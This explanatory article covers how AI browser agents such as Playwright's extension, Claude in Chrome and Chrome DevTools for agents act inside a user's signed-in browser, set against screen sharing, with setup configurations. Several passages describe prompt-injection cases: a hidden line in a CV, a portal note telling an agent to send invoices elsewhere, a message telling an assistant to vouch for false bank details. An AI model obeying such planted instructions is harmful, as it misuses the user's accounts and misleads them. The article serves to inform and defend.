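# Letting an AI agent control your browser through a shared tab: how it works and what it risks

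## What it means to let an agent operate your browser

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. A browser agent opens web pages, clicks, types and submits forms. Some browser agents work in a fresh browser with no accounts signed in. Others work in the browser a person uses every day on their own computer, already signed in to their email, bank and employer's systems.

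Agent access to the everyday browser is now a mass-market feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* extension for Chrome had 11 million users in early December 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, which does much the same with Claude models, comes with every paid plan. A smaller extension, Microsoft's *Playwright MCP Bridge*, lets other agents work in tabs the user already has open. Some companies have built agentic browsers, which have the agent built in. OpenAI has retired its own, Atlas, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working.

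Suppose a user wants their employer to reimburse them for an order. The invoice is in a supplier's web portal, where the user is signed in. The user asks an agent to download it and file a claim in the employer's expenses system, which is open in another tab. This is an ordinary request; OpenAI lists filing expenses and downloading files in bulk among the uses of its extension. The agent has to read a page on one site, transfer a file and some figures to another, and submit a request for money in the user's name.

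### The parts and where they run

The browser runs on the user's computer and keeps a browser profile there, which stores one user's cookies, saved passwords, history, extensions and settings. A connecting program runs alongside the browser and turns the agent's requests into browser commands. For agents that use Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for controlling browsers by program, the connecting program is an MCP server. An MCP server offers tools to an AI model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Playwright's server includes tools for opening an address, clicking an element, filling in a form and uploading a file. When the tab belongs to the user's own browser, a bridge extension can pass the server's commands to it.

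Google's counterpart, Chrome DevTools for agents, also uses a local MCP server. It connects to the browser through the DevTools Protocol, a command language that lets other programs inspect and control Chrome and related browsers. OpenAI's version pairs its extension with an app on the user's computer.

The agent may be a desktop app or a coding assistant in a terminal window. The model that makes its choices usually runs on the provider's servers. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), Md Imran Hossen, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, describes the cycle that connects the two. The software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions, and the software executes them in the browser. The cycle then repeats with the resulting page.

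So page content repeatedly leaves the computer. Playwright's server normally supplies an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page's elements and their roles. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. Conversations in the extension's side panel go into the user's saved history, and the user can open them on other devices. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI keeps no separate full record of what its agent does in Chrome, but it stores whatever enters the model's context, including page text and screenshots. In the expense task, the page content could include the supplier's prices, the delivery address and the names of colleagues who approve claims.

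The DevTools server that connects the agent to your browser gives page content to the agent, which passes it to whichever company runs the model. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* says the server runs locally and sends no browser data or session tokens to Google, but that assurance doesn't cover what the agent sends to the model's company.

### Why the agent's actions count as the user's

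HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, doesn't link one request to the next, so websites need a way to recognise a user who has already signed in. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a standard reference for web developers, describes the usual method. After the user submits a name and password, the server checks them and replies with a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the browser as signed in. The browser stores the cookie and sends it with each later request to that site. As long as the identifier in the cookie is still valid, the server returns the user's own pages.

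After the user signs in with a password and any code from a phone, the cookie stands in for both, which is why a thief who copies one can take over a bank account without knowing the password. An agent in the user's browser doesn't need to copy the cookie. When it clicks a link, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for a human click, and the site receives a request from a valid session. Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* says that an agent connected to a signed-in browser "can effectively act on your behalf". Anthropic says that users remain responsible for what the agent sends, buys or changes for them. For example, a user is responsible for an incorrect expense claim even if the agent entered the wrong amount.

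Browsers do have a strong internal barrier, the same-origin policy, but it was built against a different danger. Suppose a user has a bank open in one tab and a mailbox in another, then follows a link to a hostile website. The browser holds valid cookies for both accounts. If any page could use them freely, a script on the hostile page could read the user's bank statement and send messages from the mailbox. The same-origin policy stops pages from one origin from reading or changing pages from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port that identifies a website. All three must match exactly, so the encrypted (https) and unencrypted (http) versions of a site are different origins even when the host name is identical.

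*Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, describes the rule's aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Under the rule, a page may generally send requests to another origin, because links between sites depend on them, but it may not read the replies.

These restrictions don't stop the person at the keyboard from reading a security code in the mailbox and typing it into the bank's page. An agent with access to both can do the same, reading a page on one origin and acting on another in its next step. This makes it, in Hossen's words, "itself a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates". An agent that couldn't cross between origins would be safer, but it couldn't do the expense task, which requires copying figures from the supplier's portal into the employer's system.

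Only the agent's own judgement about whose wishes to follow then protects the mailbox from the hostile page. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, security researchers at the University of Washington, argue that when an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy becomes only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

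### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text or images that it wrongly treats as instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or the model, only a place to write something the agent will later read. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them, whereas database software can keep commands and data strictly apart. On the supplier's portal,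 the hidden line could be in a delivery note or a message from another customer, and it could tell the agent to send the user's other invoices to an outside address.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The name comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, who described a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explains in *The Confused Deputy* that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart, so it used its own permission to write to a file the user had chosen.

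Hossen finds the same structure in a browser agent. The signed-in session supplies the authority, and the page the agent is reading can supply the target, such as a button to press or an address to enter. Websites already defend against an older form of this attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page causes the browser to send a request with the user's cookies attached. The standard defence checks that the request came from the site's own form. An agent opens and fills in that form, so its request passes the check even if a hostile page prompted it. Older confused deputies could be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack, since they may never eliminate the flaw.

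### What people mean by sharing a tab

In a video call, sharing a tab means using screen capture, which streams video of a tab, window or screen that the user has agreed to share. An agent that receives the stream can see the supplier's portal and explain where the download button is, but the user has to press it because the stream carries only pictures, not commands. A single picture can also let an agent see what the user sees. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Appshots, a feature that attaches an image of the frontmost Mac window to a chat, along with any text the app makes available. Apple's macOS has separate permissions for seeing the screen and controlling apps, so OpenAI's tool for operating desktop apps needs both Screen Recording and Accessibility.

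"Share" has a much broader meaning in the Chrome extension store, where Microsoft summarizes its bridge extension as "Share browser tabs with Playwright MCP server". Sharing a tab this way lets a program send commands to it. The agent can press the download button itself, on a page where the user is signed in. It may also be able to leave that page, since opening an address is one of the basic tools of Playwright's server. When a tab moves to a new site, the browser sends any cookies it has for that site. Unless some other control confines the tab, an agent given the supplier's tab could therefore open the user's mailbox and find the user signed in there too, even though the user may have meant to give it access only to the supplier's site.

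A user can also give the agent access to the whole browser profile. Google's auto-connect feature attaches the agent to the running browser. Google states that the agent can then access all data in the profile, including open tabs, cookies and data that websites store in the browser. The agent no longer has to navigate to the mailbox, because it can already access the open tab. Google advises using the feature only with agents the user trusts.

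A user can instead give the agent its own browser. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sessions on the user's device, and it can keep working after the user closes the laptop. For the expense task, the user would sign in to the portal and the expenses system through a secure form that hides the username and password from the model. The agent would not have access to the user's bank account or mailbox unless the user also signed in to them in the cloud browser.

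A separate browser limits the agent's authority but doesn't remove it. Once the user signs in to the expenses system there, the agent can act as the user, and the sign-in carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A separate browser can also run on the user's own computer. Playwright and Google's DevTools server both start a new one there by default, and Anthropic gives people new to browser use a built-in browser by default. Even these browsers can accumulate signed-in accounts over time. For example, Playwright's server keeps cookies and sign-ins between sessions unless configured not to.

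### Why people grant the access

Even if a separate browser is safer, the everyday one is appealing mainly because the user is already signed in. Google acknowledges that agents often fail when asked to sign in by themselves. Many company systems can only be reached through a single sign-on service or a private network, which a fresh browser cannot get through. Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* recommends its extension for sites with two-factor checks, where the user has already entered the code, and for pages that depend on other extensions the user has installed. OpenAI also acknowledges that some websites block automated cloud browsers but work normally in the user's own.

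An agent in your browser can also start from where you are in a task, such as after a developer has spent twenty minutes reproducing a fault, or when a buyer is halfway through a complicated checkout. Programs often have no way to use older internal tools except through a browser. Someone who has to fetch forty invoices from a portal with no bulk download has an obvious reason to let an agent do it.

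The providers advise limiting some of these uses. OpenAI tells users to try its in-app browser first for public pages and to keep the Chrome extension for tasks that need a signed-in account. Anthropic advertises its extension for internal tools, admin consoles and invoice systems, but its safety guidance strongly advises against using it on work accounts that hold sensitive company data. An expenses system could easily be an internal tool that holds such data.

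## What screen sharing does and does not let an agent do

A user who doesn't want an agent to submit expense claims can share their screen, get the agent's advice, and do the clicking themselves. A web-based assistant can view the shared screen through the same browser feature that video-calling sites use.

### How a browser starts a screen share

A share begins when a web app calls getDisplayMedia(), a browser function for capturing the screen. W3C's *Screen Capture* (2026), a working draft that may change, specifies what the browser must do next. The browser must reject the call unless the app's page is in focus and the user has recently clicked or pressed something on it. Each call uses up the click, so a page can't turn one click into a series of requests.

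The browser then shows a picker, where the user chooses a tab, a window or a whole screen. The app may state a preference, and the browser may reorder the list to match, but the browser must still offer every choice. W3C strongly recommends that browsers steer people away from sharing a whole screen. Once the user has chosen, the app receives a stream with one video track and sometimes an audio track. The audio can cover more than the video, such as the whole computer's sound with video of one window, and the browser must get the user's consent before including it. The app can't switch the stream to another tab unless the user allows it through the browser.

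Browsers are not allowed to remember a user's consent to screen sharing. A site can hold lasting permission to use a camera or microphone, as W3C's *Media Capture and Streams* explains, but it has to ask for the screen every time. A user who shared the expenses system with an assistant on Monday has to choose the tab again on Tuesday.

The rules for showing that a screen capture is running come from those for cameras and microphones. In a message to the group drafting those rules, Martin Thomson (2014) described one signal for a recording in progress and another for a site that could start recording without asking. A screen share needs only the first, because no site can hold lasting permission to capture the screen. W3C advises browsers to make the indicator prominent, let users check exactly what they are sharing, and give them a way to stop.

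These rules apply to browsers. A desktop app such as Zoom's captures the screen with the operating system's permission (Screen Recording on a Mac) and doesn't have to use the browser's picker.

### Why the app can see the page but not operate it

An app that receives the stream can't operate the page, because getDisplayMedia() has no command for pressing a button, typing or opening an address. The app doesn't receive the tab's cookies or underlying text either, so the agent has to read the invoice total from the picture.

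Screen sharing can still expose content that the same-origin policy protects. Suppose a user shares their whole screen with a hostile web app, then clicks a link in the app that opens their mailbox. The user is already signed in, so the inbox loads as usual. The app can't read the page directly, but it can read the inbox in the video.

W3C therefore encourages browsers to warn users against sharing tabs, or screens on which browser windows are visible. The danger is greatest when the app can influence what those windows show. W3C also strongly advises browsers to require more than a simple prompt for this kind of sharing, and suggests a step comparable to installing software. Chrome lets users share tabs, windows and screens through an ordinary prompt, which leaves them to judge whether the app is trustworthy.

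### Chrome's exception: scrolling and zooming

Chrome's Captured Surface Control does give a web app limited control of a shared tab, letting it scroll the tab and change its zoom. In *Scroll and zoom a captured tab*, a guide for Chrome developers, François Beaufort explains that without this feature, presenters have to leave the video call to scroll a shared document, and lose sight of the chat and the other participants. The feature works in Chrome 136 and later on desktop, and only when the user has shared a tab.

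To scroll or zoom the shared tab, the app needs a permission separate from the user's choice of tab. Chrome asks the user for it when the app first tries to do either, and can show the prompt only in response to a user action such as a click. The website can also restrict the feature. By default, according to MDN's *Using the Captured Surface Control API*, only content from the website's own origin may use it, which excludes advertisements and other content embedded from elsewhere.

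To let the user scroll the shared tab, the app selects part of its own page, usually the tab's preview. When the user scrolls over that area, the browser passes the movement to the shared tab, where the site can't distinguish it from ordinary scrolling. Under W3C's draft specification for the feature, the browser passes on only the user's own scrolling and ignores any that the app's code simulates. So an agent in the app can't scroll through a long invoice by itself, but it can ask the user to scroll.

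The draft similarly lets the app change the zoom only at the moment the user takes certain deliberate actions. Beaufort's guide describes a looser rule, under which the app can make further calls once the user has granted permission. The difference matters little, since changing the zoom can't submit a claim.

An app could still trick the user into revealing more of a page. It could lay an invisible element over a list of messages, so that scrolling the list also scrolls the shared tab. W3C acknowledges this, so it sees no point in restricting which elements may forward scrolling to the tab. The app would see more of the page but still couldn't press a button on it.

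Chrome may extend these controls. When Google released the feature, Elad Alon wrote in *Intent to Ship* (2025) that other gestures might follow if web developers needed them, after a separate privacy and security review. Mozilla and Apple had not yet taken official positions on the feature, although their representatives supported its purpose.

### Capture Handle: when the shared site cooperates

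An app normally isn't told which site is in the shared tab, and the site isn't told that an app is capturing it. W3C's *Capture Handle* (2025), another working draft, describes how a site can identify itself. The site gives the browser a label of up to 1,024 characters, decides whether to reveal its origin, and either lists the apps that may read this information or allows every app to read it. When a permitted app captures the tab, the browser gives that app the label.

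W3C's main example is a presentation. The slide program puts an identifier for the current session in its label. The video-calling app reads the label, displays buttons for moving through the slides, and sends the slide program a message when the user clicks one. Capture Handle doesn't carry that message, so the two programs need another way to send it, such as a server they both use.

An expenses system could work with an agent in the same way, by identifying the open claim and accepting a command to show the next one. The system's developers would decide which commands it accepts, and its own code would carry them out. On a supplier's portal without this support, the agent can still only watch.

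Capture Handle can also help when a user shares the wrong tab. An app can recognise the mistake from the label and ask the user to confirm, but only if the site in that tab has chosen to identify itself.

### Channels that let an agent click and type

An agent can't press the download button on an ordinary site without a second channel that carries commands back to the computer. Several kinds of software provide one, and some give the agent access to far more than the tab the user has in mind.

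Meeting and remote-desktop programs can let another person control the computer once the user approves a request. Cube Technology's *Security Stop Press: Hackers Exploit Zoom Remote Control to Hijack Devices* describes how a group called Elusive Comet abused this feature. The attackers invited people to fake interviews, using bogus booking links and emails that imitated Bloomberg. During the call they changed their display name to "Zoom" and requested remote control, so the request looked like a notice from the program. Trail of Bits, the security firm that uncovered the campaign, warned that people used to approving Zoom's prompts could hand over control of their whole computer. The attackers were human, but someone sharing a screen with an AI assistant could just as easily approve a control request without reading it.

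An agent can also get access through operating-system permissions. On a Mac, an app with Screen Recording permission but not Accessibility permission can view the screen but can't use these permissions to click or type.

A browser extension or the DevTools Protocol gives the agent control inside the browser, where it can use the accounts the user is signed in to. This can be harder to notice than ordinary remote control, where the user might see the pointer moving or text appearing. The security company Sophos, writing about an older Zoom bug on Macs, explained that commands sent through a debugging port usually bypass an app's normal interface. The DevTools Protocol is also a debugging interface. Unless the browser displays a warning, the user may see only the page changing, or nothing if the tab is in the background.

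| Channel | What the agent sees | What it can do | How the user notices | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser screen share | Video of the chosen tab, window or screen | Watch and advise | A picker each time, then an indicator | Video-calling sites |
| Screen share with Captured Surface Control | Video of the chosen tab | Advise, while the app passes on the user's scrolling and changes the zoom | A separate permission prompt | Video-calling sites in Chrome |
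| Remote control in a meeting or remote-desktop program | The shared screen | Click and type, possibly anywhere on the computer | A request to approve, then a moving pointer | Zoom's remote control |
| Operating-system permissions | Whatever the screen-recording permission covers | Click and type in desktop apps | A permission in system settings, then changes in the app | OpenAI's tool for desktop apps |
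| Browser extension | Text or screenshots of the tabs it can reach | Click, type and open addresses with the user's sign-ins | Changes in the page, if the tab is in view | ChatGPT for Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Playwright MCP Bridge |
| DevTools Protocol | Up to every open tab and the profile's stored data | Nearly anything the user can do in the browser | Any browser warning, and changes in the page | Chrome DevTools for agents |

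OpenAI's Appshots is closest to a screen share, although it sends a single picture instead of continuous video. Claude in Chrome also works from pictures, but it can click and type too. An assistant that "looks at the screen" may or may not be able to act on it, so the user has to check which other permissions it has.

### The risks of sight alone

An agent that can only watch still receives everything you share. If you share your whole screen, that includes other windows and any message that appears in a notification. Sharing a single tab keeps most of this out, because other windows and system notifications are outside the tab's content. But the tab may still show more than the task requires, such as colleagues' claims in the expenses system.

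Showing private information only for a moment does little to protect it. W3C points out that a person struggles to take in something so brief, but a machine probably doesn't. HotHardware's *This Zoom Screen-Sharing Security Flaw Might Be Leaking Your Private Data* reported that a bug, catalogued in 2021, sometimes let participants see parts of a screen that the presenter had never shared. The other windows appeared only briefly, but Tom's Guide's *Zoom security flaw lets other people see way too much* noted that anyone recording the meeting could go back and look for them. An assistant that saves its screenshots keeps a similar record.

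One-time codes are another danger. Suppose the user's phone forwards text messages to the computer, and a notification shows a code from the bank during the share. An agent that can only watch can't type the code into the user's browser, but a criminal who already had the password and could see the stream might use the code on another computer before it expired. With a trustworthy assistant, the code would more likely be saved in the conversation and soon expire. A visible password or recovery code would be worse because it could work for months.

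The screen can also contain instructions aimed at the agent. A message in the supplier's portal might give false bank details and tell any AI assistant to present them as confirmed. The agent can't make the payment, but it may tell the user that the details are correct, and the user may then pay the wrong account. If the agent has other tools, such as access to the user's email, the instructions could lead it to misuse them. How often such attacks work depends on the model and its defences.

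### The Zoom flaw of August 2026

Screen-sharing software can itself give an attacker access to a device. On 11 August 2026, the security firm A Security published a set of Zoom flaws under the name Zoomsday. The flaws were in the annotation feature, which lets people draw on a shared screen, and they allowed one meeting participant to run code on another's device.

Zoom sends an annotation as drawing instructions, as Privacy Guides' *Severe Zoom Vulnerabilities Allow Malicious Meeting Participants to Take Over Your Device* (2026) explains, and the receiving app processes them automatically. The Next Web's *Zoom fixed three bugs that let anyone on a call take over* (2026) reports that the instructions contained counts of the data that followed, and that the app used those counts without checking them. A false count could make the app write past the end of a 128-byte block of memory and overwrite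 the record of where the program should continue, giving the attacker a way to run their own code. Another flaw let the app accept annotations without checking which participant had sent them.

Anyone using an unpatched Zoom app in the same meeting as an attacker was exposed, even if they clicked nothing and weren't sharing their screen. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Helps Researchers Uncover Zoom Zero-Click RCE in Less Than a Day*, a participant could attack the presenter, and a compromised presenter could potentially attack everyone else. The attacker had to get into the meeting first, and Malwarebytes' *“Zoomsday” flaws could let one Zoom participant attack another* (2026) lists several ways to do so, including using a leaked link or a compromised account, or posing as an expected guest.

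Because of a flaw in Zoom, a user who had agreed only to let others watch could have lost control of the whole computer, including its files, camera and microphone. In its security bulletins, Zoom (2026) rated this flaw 8.3 out of 10 for severity. It gave the same score to a second flaw that could let an attacker run code, and 6.5 to a third that could disrupt another participant's app. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Zoom Products* (2026) lists a fourth, rated 7.1, and advises users to install the updates that address all four.

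Zoom released fixes for the three main flaws in June and July, before A Security published its findings. Zoom Workplace, the main app, includes them from version 7.1.5 onward, or 7.0.6 on the older branch. Zoom Rooms, the meeting-room software, includes them from 7.1.5, and the Windows client for virtual desktops from 7.0.11 or 6.6.16, depending on the branch.

Some people were exposed without using Zoom's own app. Other companies build Zoom's Video SDK, a kit for adding video calls, into products such as telehealth and banking apps. Zoom added the kit to its list of affected products only on 14 August, with a fix in version 2.6.5. LMG Security's *Zoomsday* (2026) points out that users of those products can't patch the kit themselves and have to wait for the app's maker to do it. Zoom had also put a temporary fix on its servers, but that fix couldn't protect end-to-end encrypted meetings,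 because the servers can't read the traffic they would need to filter.

MS-ISAC's *A Vulnerability in Zoom Clients Could Allow for Remote Code Execution* (2026) listed no reports of real attacks as of 12 August, and LMG Security knew of none on 21 August. Old versions of Zoom are still risky to use. A Security built a working attack in under a day with fewer than 20 prompts to publicly available AI models, although a researcher had found the bug by tracing a live call by hand. Malwarebytes recommends updating Zoom and turning off annotation and remote control when a meeting doesn't need them.

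## Connecting an agent to an open tab with Playwright

Playwright can send an agent's commands to a browser in three ways. It can use a browser extension that passes them to a tab the user picks, connect to Chrome through a debugging connection the user has allowed, or connect through a local port to a second copy of Chrome that the user has started. All three use the DevTools Protocol, but they differ in what the user has to approve and in whether the agent gets the user's everyday profile or a separate one.

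Playwright's server needs Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The user adds a few lines to the settings of the agent program, such as Claude Desktop, VS Code or Codex, and the program then starts the server automatically.

### Sharing a tab through the extension

The user first installs Microsoft's Playwright Extension in Chrome or Edge. Microsoft renamed it from Playwright MCP Bridge in April 2026, according to NewReleases, a site that republishes software release notes. Some of Playwright's own instructions still use the old name. The extension's Chrome store page, *Playwright Extension*, shows 40,000 users.

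Next, the user adds these lines to the agent program's settings:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "playwright": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest", "--extension"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `npx` command downloads and runs the server. The `--extension` option makes the server connect to the user's own browser instead of opening a new one. When the agent first tries to use the browser, a page appears where the user chooses a tab (in the expense task, the supplier's portal) and approves the connection. By default, the user has to approve every new connection. Connected tabs go into a green tab group labelled "Playwright", which NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.71* lists among the changes of April 2026.

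Each browser profile has its own extensions. Playwright connects to the last used profile that has the Playwright extension, unless the user specifies another with `--profile-dir-name`. Someone who keeps work and private accounts in separate Chrome profiles can install the extension only in the work profile, so the agent starts without the private sign-ins.

In this mode, the server ignores its other browser settings, according to the extension guide hosted on Mintlify, a documentation platform. A user who added `--isolated` to the lines above to get a clean profile would still give the agent their everyday profile.

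### One click, from the model to the page and back

Suppose the agent has read the supplier's portal and chosen to download the invoice. Its latest accessibility snapshot lists the download button with a short reference, such as `e5`. The model returns a `browser_click` tool call with that reference, and the agent program passes it to the MCP server on the user's computer.

The server uses the Playwright library to find the button and translate the click into DevTools Protocol commands that move the mouse to the button's position, press and release. It can't send these commands directly to the extension, because a Chrome extension can't open a port for other programs to connect to. Instead, Playwright and the extension both connect to a relay, which is a small server on the same computer. They use WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions. In the relay's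 source code, Microsoft defines one address for Playwright and another for the extension.

The copy of the extension's code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows that each command is a message with a number, a method name and parameters. The extension passes the command to `chrome.debugger`, a browser feature that lets extensions use the DevTools Protocol on a tab. Chrome then performs the click in the supplier's tab. The page responds as if the user had clicked, and the browser attaches the session cookie to the invoice request.

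Chrome's reply goes back through the extension and the relay to Playwright, with the same number as the command. Chrome also reports events, such as the tab loading a new address. The server waits, by default half a second, for anything the click has started. It then takes a new snapshot and returns it to the agent program, which sends it to the model.

The relay can pass commands to a signed-in browser, so it has to reject unauthorised connections. Since August 2026 it has checked the Host and Origin headers of incoming connections, according to NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.79*. These headers help it recognise connections from web pages. Playwright's MCP server previously lacked such a check, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-9611.

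### What Chrome allows an extension to do

The DevTools Protocol sorts its commands into domains. For security reasons Chrome gives extensions only some of them, and Chrome for Developers' *chrome.debugger* lists 27:

| Purpose | Domains open to extensions |
|---|---|
| Reading and changing the page | Page, DOM, DOMSnapshot, Accessibility, CSS, Overlay |
| Running and examining code | Runtime, Debugger, DOMDebugger, Console, Log, Inspector |
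| Clicking, typing and imitating other devices | Input, Emulation |
| Watching and altering network traffic | Network, Fetch, IO |
| Stored data | Storage, CacheStorage, Database |
| Simulating security keys | WebAuthn |
| Finding and attaching to frames and workers | Target |
| Measuring performance and checking for faults | Tracing, Profiler, Performance, Audits, WebAudio |

Chrome's list leaves out domains such as Browser, which contains commands for the whole program, such as closing it. The restriction has little effect on an agent operating a page, because Runtime alone can run any JavaScript in the tab, and Input can imitate the user's mouse and keyboard. The list also restricts only the kinds of command, not the sites, so an extension can use the same domains on a bank's page as on a supplier's.

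While an extension uses the debugger, Chrome shows a bar at the top of the window with a cancel button. Pressing the button ends the debugging session, and Chrome notifies the extension that the user cancelled it. Closing the tab also ends the session. An extension can be attached without the bar showing, because a program can hide the bar by starting Chrome with the `--silent-debugger-extension-api` switch. With Microsoft's extension, the user has a second sign in the green tab group, which also shows which tabs the agent has.

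### Whether the agent can open other tabs

The first version of the extension couldn't follow anything outside the shared tab. Max Schmitt, a Playwright developer, listed this limitation when adding the feature, citing links that open a new tab or window as the example. If the supplier's portal opened each invoice in a new tab, the agent couldn't follow it there.

The limit came from `chrome.debugger`, where each connection covers one tab. Puppeteer, Google's library for controlling browsers, has the same restriction when it runs inside an extension. To work in a new tab, the program must open it through a different browser feature and then connect to it separately.

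Microsoft has since built this into its extension. The server's May 2026 release notes list support for multiple tabs (NewReleases, *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.74*). According to the release notes for Playwright's command-line tool, the tool's commands for opening and listing tabs also work through the extension (NewReleases, *github microsoft/playwright-cli v0.1.12*). In August Microsoft removed the older protocol, under which trying to open a tab only produced an error.

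So an agent that starts in the supplier's tab can now open the expenses system in a second tab, where the user is already signed in. This makes the expense task easier because the user has to share only one tab, but the agent can also open the user's mailbox in the same way.

A reader of Microsoft's guide, *Playwright MCP Chrome Extension*, could easily conclude that the agent is confined to the chosen tab. The guide does say that the assistant uses the state of the user's default profile. But Mintlify's copy, from April 2026, describes choosing a tab as a way to control which page the assistant will work with, and doesn't mention opening others.

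It is unclear from the guide and the release notes whether the agent can also take over a tab that the user opened but never shared. Before starting a task, a user can test this by leaving a harmless page open outside the green group and asking the agent to list its tabs, which Playwright shows by title and address. If the harmless page appears, the agent can at least see what else the user has open.

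The configuration line did not change when the extension gained these abilities. It specifies the `latest` version of the server, and Chrome normally updates extensions automatically. Someone who set up the connection in early 2026, when the agent had only one tab, may now be allowing it to open more without having changed anything.

### The token that skips the approval

Approving each connection is tedious for someone who runs an agent many times a day. The extension therefore offers a token, a secret string that is unique to the browser profile. The user copies it from the extension's status page and adds it to the server's settings, next to `args`:

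```json
"env": { "PLAYWRIGHT_MCP_EXTENSION_TOKEN": "your-token-here" }
```

The extension then accepts the server's connections without the user's approval. The user also no longer chooses the tab, because that choice is normally made on the approval page. No other step requires a person at the computer, so an agent with the token can connect at night, or whenever a scheduled job starts it, and use any account that is signed in. Chrome's bar and the green group still appear, but the user will notice them only when looking at the screen.

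The token also works like a password stored in a text file. Another program on the computer that can read the file can use the token to connect without the user seeing a request. Coding assistants' settings are often in the project's folder, so a user may accidentally publish the token with their code. The token also weakens another safeguard, the idle timeout that users can set in Playwright. After the timeout, the next action goes through the connection procedure again, but with the token that procedure no longer involves the user.

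Using the token is reasonable for automated tests if the profile contains only test accounts. For an expense claim filed once a month, using it saves a few seconds but removes the main check on who is connecting.

### Why Chrome closed the debugging port to everyday profiles

Before there were extensions for this, people usually let another program control Chrome by starting Chrome with the `--remote-debugging-port=9222` switch. Chrome then accepts DevTools Protocol commands on port 9222 of localhost. Malware can start Chrome with the same switch.

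In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for other programs to read Chrome's cookies from the disk. Harris (2025) reports in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that this substantially reduced account theft, but that more attackers then turned to remote debugging. Their malware connected to Chrome's debugging port and extracted the cookies there instead of decrypting them, a method that had been public since 2018.

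Chrome 136, released in 2025, therefore ignores the debugging port switch and the related `--remote-debugging-pipe` switch when Chrome uses its default data directory, which contains the user's everyday profiles. The switches work only together with `--user-data-dir`, which points Chrome to a different folder. Chrome uses a different encryption key there, so malware can't copy the everyday profile into the new folder and read its cookies.

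A user can still connect an agent through a port, but only to a separate profile. On Linux, the command to start that browser looks like this:

```
google-chrome --remote-debugging-port=9222 --user-data-dir=/path/to/agent-profile
```

In the server's settings, the `args` line becomes:

```json
"args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest", "--cdp-endpoint=http://localhost:9222"]
```

The new browser opens with no accounts signed in. For the expense task, the user signs in to the portal and the expenses system in that browser, then asks the agent to start. Playwright's *Attach & Detach* gives the first command without `--user-data-dir`. Chrome 136 and later ignore this shorter version if it would open the everyday profile, but Chrome for Testing, a version of Chrome made for automation, still accepts it.

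The same `--cdp-endpoint` option can connect to Edge, a browser run by a cloud service, or desktop apps built on Electron, which are Chrome-based programs that run in their own window. Connecting to the port requires no approval or password, and other programs on the computer can also use it while the browser is running. This is a good reason to close the browser when the task is done.

### Allowing a connection to the everyday browser

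The change in Chrome 136 also affected developers who wanted an agent to work in their own signed-in browser. In December 2025, Google made this possible again if the user consents. *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (Chrome for Developers, 2025) describes the procedure, which requires Chrome 144 or later.

1. In the browser the agent is to use, open `chrome://inspect/#remote-debugging` and turn on remote debugging.
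2. Add one of the lines below to the agent program's settings.
3. Ask the agent to do something in the browser, and click Allow when Chrome shows its dialog.

For Playwright, the line names the browser's release channel, which can also be a test version of Chrome or a version of Edge:

```json
"args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest", "--cdp-endpoint=chrome"]
```

Google's own server uses a different option:

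```json
"args": ["chrome-devtools-mcp@latest", "--autoConnect"]
```

Chrome keeps remote debugging off until the user enables it, and shows the dialog every time Google's server requests a session. The dialog is meant to stop the kind of misuse behind the restriction in Chrome 136. Malware can secretly add a switch to the command that starts Chrome, but a dialog alerts the user and requires a click. Playwright's instructions for the channel option don't mention the dialog, but they rely on the same Chrome setting, so it should appear there too.

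During the session, Chrome shows a banner with the words "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software". The wording suits a developer testing a website, but an office worker might not connect it with the assistant they asked to file a claim. The banner also doesn't identify which tabs the agent is using.

With this method, the user can't choose which tab to share, because the dialog grants access to the whole profile. Access can also outlast the session. Playwright's example of connecting to a running Chrome includes a command that saves the browser's state, including sign-ins, to a file for later use in a browser without a visible window. The saved sign-ins work until they expire, and Chrome doesn't show its dialog when another browser uses them.

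Developers have good reasons to accept this. For example, a developer who notices a failed network request in Chrome's developer tools can select it and ask the agent to investigate. But an agent doesn't need any of those tools to file an expense claim.

### Letting Playwright open its own browser

Without any connection option, Playwright opens its own browser. By default, this browser has a persistent profile, which Playwright stores in a cache folder on the computer and reuses next time. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, the folder's name depends on the browser and on the project the agent program has open, so a sign-in made for one project isn't available in another. Deleting the folder clears the profile. Only one browser can use a profile at a time, so the server fails to start if the profile is already in use.

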